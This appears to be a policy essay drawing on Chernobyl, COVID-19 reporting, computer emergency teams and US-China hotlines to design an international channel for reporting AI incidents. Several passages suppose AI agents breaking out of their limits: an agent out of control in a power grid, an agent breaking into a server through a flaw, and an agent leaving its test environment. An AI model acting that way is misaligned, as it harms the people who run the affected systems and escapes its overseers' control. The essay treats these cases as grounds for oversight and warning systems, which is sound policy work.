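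The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats began asking questions in Moscow. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. A state must report the time, place and nature of an accident to the countries it may affect and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

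Two details of the convention are useful for AI. The text published by the United Nations covers accidents at facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction, so private ownership of a reactor doesn't exempt a government from reporting. The duty also applies when a release is likely but hasn't happened, which covers some near-misses.

Under the 1986 nuclear accident notification convention, the state that had the accident decides whether the release could matter to other states. It must notify "forthwith", but the text sets no deadline in hours (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Accidents with nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of facilities and activities. States may report accidents outside the list but don't have to (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

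Soviet reporting of accidents did improve in 1986. In October, after an explosion near Bermuda on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, Moscow informed Washington within about a day. The convention was not yet in force, so embarrassment over Chernobyl may have mattered more.

The convention did much less in 2017. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. The amounts were too small to endanger Europeans. No country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for processing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and the monitoring evidence was not enough to make any government admit to a release.

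### The first weeks of COVID-19

WHO's member states rewrote the International Health Regulations after the SARS epidemic of 2003. A country that detects an urgent health event must assess it within 48 hours. If the event meets at least two of four criteria, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The criteria are that the event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, and carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

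On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. WHO heard about the outbreak the next day by three routes, according to *COVID-19*, the May 2021 main report of an international inquiry, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Health officials in Taiwan saw a news report and emailed WHO. WHO's monitoring system picked up a machine translation of the same report on a disease-alert website. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan.

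None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. WHO asked for more information on 1 January, and Chinese officials briefed it on 3 January about the first 44 cases. Counted from the notices of 30 December, the two deadlines together would have expired on 2 January. But the second deadline runs from the end of the assessment, so a late report can still meet it if the assessment was slow. The American and European laws on AI incidents have a similar weakness, since their deadlines run from discovery.

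WHO alerted every government on 5 January. Some important facts took longer to come out. A laboratory in Wuhan had worked out almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but the public did not get a sequence until 11 January. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. The panel thinks WHO could have told countries much earlier to assume this. WHO's first mission also reached Wuhan on 20 January. WHO had no power to enter sooner without permission. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who co-chaired the panel, said that all it can do is "ask to be invited in", according to CKPG Today's *Panel*.

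WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments did little in response. The panel calls February "a lost month", and by 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the regulations, though a binding treaty, slow countries down more than they help them act. But China took days to report the first cases to WHO in 2020, compared with about three months in the SARS epidemic. Faster news and laboratories probably explain much of the improvement. The panel also criticised the governments that received the warnings. Its *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) recounts that Thailand opened its emergency centre by 4 January and Vietnam's government ordered an action plan on 16 January. Both had roughly the same information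 as governments that waited until March.

States have since amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This may help, but most governments had ignored the existing alarm.

### Computer emergency teams

National computer emergency teams warn each other about attacks and help organisations in their country respond. The first team opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a graduate student's self-copying program disabled thousands of machines. When another such program spread in 1989, the new teams communicated poorly. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members around the world, including China's national team.

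No treaty obliges these teams to report to each other. They share because they need warnings themselves and because the same engineers deal with each other week after week. They mark each message with a colour to show how far recipients may pass it on. Red, for example, limits it to the people in the conversation, and green allows sharing with the wider community of defenders.

Exchange between rival countries can work even when a company starts it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, and its volunteers had a fix ready about two weeks later. The warning helped defenders in both countries, but Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not told them promptly.

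EternalBlue is a less encouraging example. The American National Security Agency used this tool, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years without telling Microsoft, because a warning would have meant losing a weapon. The agency told the company only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool, *The Washington Post* reported in 2017. Microsoft released a repair that March. In May, attackers used the same flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals had received urgent alerts telling them to install the repair, but many recipients did not act on them, and Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts.

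Politics can also interrupt information sharing. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Governments have also tried using a formal channel for cyber incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about them through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which had exchanged arms control notices since 1988. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia denied interfering. The channel was built to clear up misunderstandings, so it was of little use against a deliberate operation.

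### Calls to Beijing

In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government said the bombing was a mistake. The two governments had set up a direct line the year before, but when President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, Jiang did not take his call for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing there. For hours American officials could not reach a senior Chinese official by telephone. The two defence ministries added their own hotline in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused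 a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

Chinese officials had reasons for their silence that better equipment would not have removed. A Chinese officer can't easily discuss a crisis before the leadership has decided its position. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines in principle. They compare the lines to seat belts for a reckless driver, arguing that the Americans might send more ships and aircraft close to China if they thought a call could always prevent a disaster. In 1999 and 2001, Beijing also saw itself as the injured party and had something to gain by making Washington wait.

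Some calls did go through. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021. Intelligence had suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and he assured the Chinese general that none was coming. Like Johnson in his message about the USS Liberty, Milley was explaining that something alarming was not a threat.

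This record should worry supporters of the AI incident channel, though China may have more reason to answer a call about AI. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, it could leave calls unanswered without endangering its own people. If an American AI agent were out of control in a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers would need the American company's help to stop it.

### What the United States kept from its rivals

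In the best-known case of rivals sharing safety technology, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. American officials withheld the codes and the warhead designs. As the locks improved, engineers built them more deeply into the weapons, which made it harder to explain how a lock worked without also revealing how the weapon did.

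That made the difference when China became interested. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together from 1994 to 1999 on ways to guard and track nuclear material, but the United States did not share its locks with China. The programme ended amid American accusations that China had stolen weapon designs. A similar programme with Russia also began in 1994 and lasted until 2005.

An AI developer may face the same problem. Sharing a simple alarm that stops an agent when it leaves its test environment reveals little about the model, but a safeguard that changes the model's internal calculations may be impossible to describe usefully without also describing the model. If so, rivals would find it easier to share safety tools early, while the tools are still separate from the systems they protect.

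### How far the precedents carry over

The strongest argument against relying on these precedents is that outsiders could detect most of the earlier emergencies. Radiation drifted over Sweden and patients filled hospitals in Wuhan, so a government that kept quiet could expect someone to expose it. But Australia might never have discovered the break-in at its Medicare portal without OpenAI's email. Outsiders sometimes detect AI incidents, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but no monitoring network exists for them. A treaty copied from the 1986 convention would therefore put less pressure on an unwilling state to report incidents.

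Private ownership is a smaller difference between AI and these earlier cases than it seems. Companies run many of the world's reactors, and governments can report accidents at them because they license and inspect the plants. Epidemic warnings also start with doctors who report to a local authority. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that prompt reporting depends on a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. For AI, both the developer and its government need this capacity and willingness. The nuclear and epidemic systems relied on a domestic duty to report, so they can't show that an international channel will work without one.

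Uncertain attribution hinders the exchange of information on AI risks, as it hindered the search for the source of the ruthenium. The fear of revealing a capability is also an obstacle, as it was with EternalBlue. If a government learns that a model can break into a type of power station, its spies may want to keep the method secret, while its safety officials want to warn everyone who runs such a station.

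Supporters of exchange reply that cyber security shares most of these difficulties and still has a working system. Intruders hide, companies hold the records, and a warning can show an attacker what the defender can see. Computer emergency teams work around this by telling recipients what to fix without saying who the attacker was or how the team knows. Recipients can then check their own networks for the flaw instead of taking the sender's word for it.

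This reply works well for the first notice of an AI incident, which can be an ordinary security warning, such as "Disconnect this server, because one of our agents got in through this flaw." It is weaker for reports on why a model misbehaved, since the recipient can't confirm them from its own records. An AI developer would also be admitting its own mistake, but software companies now routinely publish flaws in their own products, and customers have come to see this as a sign of care.

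### Design features with evidence behind them

Regular use matters, even if the messages are trivial. Operators have tested the Washington-Moscow line every hour since 1963, and the Pentagon often sent baseball scores while the Kremlin sent passages of Russian literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. The line worked when Johnson needed it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing similarly need a habit of talking. But tests only show that somebody is at the other end, and neither leader used the line in the three weeks before the 1967 war.

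Technical staff should have their own line, below the one for leaders. The steady traffic between computer emergency teams supports this, as does the trouble in 1967, when leaders' messages moved faster than their diplomats. The staff also need to know whom to tell at home, or a notice may not reach the people who need it, as happened in 1995 when Norway told Russia about a rocket launch but Russian radar operators were not informed.

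The deadline for reporting an AI risk should run from the first credible suspicion. COVID-19 is the best evidence for this, because the deadline for reporting outbreaks began only after an assessment, which left room for delay while the virus spread. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement suggests that even bitter rivals will accept a duty to report incidents they can't yet explain.

Earlier cases also support a right to request information about a suspected incident. Sweden questioned the Soviet Union before it announced the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and WHO requested information from China before China briefed it in 2020. The International Health Regulations require a state to send at least a first reply to such a request within 24 hours. For AI, victims and outside researchers would have to be able to ask as well as governments, since AI has no equivalent of the radiation monitors that prompted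 Sweden's questions.

Notices should contain what the recipient needs to defend itself and little else. A Chinese company warned an American foundation about the Log4j flaw because both countries wanted it repaired. The early nuclear locks, unlike the later ones, were easy to share for the same reason.

Keeping the channel separate from other disputes would also help, although the evidence for this comes mostly from failures. Espionage accusations ended the nuclear laboratories' work with China, and Beijing has cut off military talks to protest American policy on Taiwan. The officials who negotiate tariffs also oversee the AI channel, so it starts at a disadvantage.

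Finally, recipients have to prepare before a warning arrives. Thailand and Vietnam had plans ready in January 2020. Many English hospitals, however, had not installed a software patch they had known about for weeks. A government that wants notices of AI incidents within hours should first decide who may shut down a hospital's server outside working hours.
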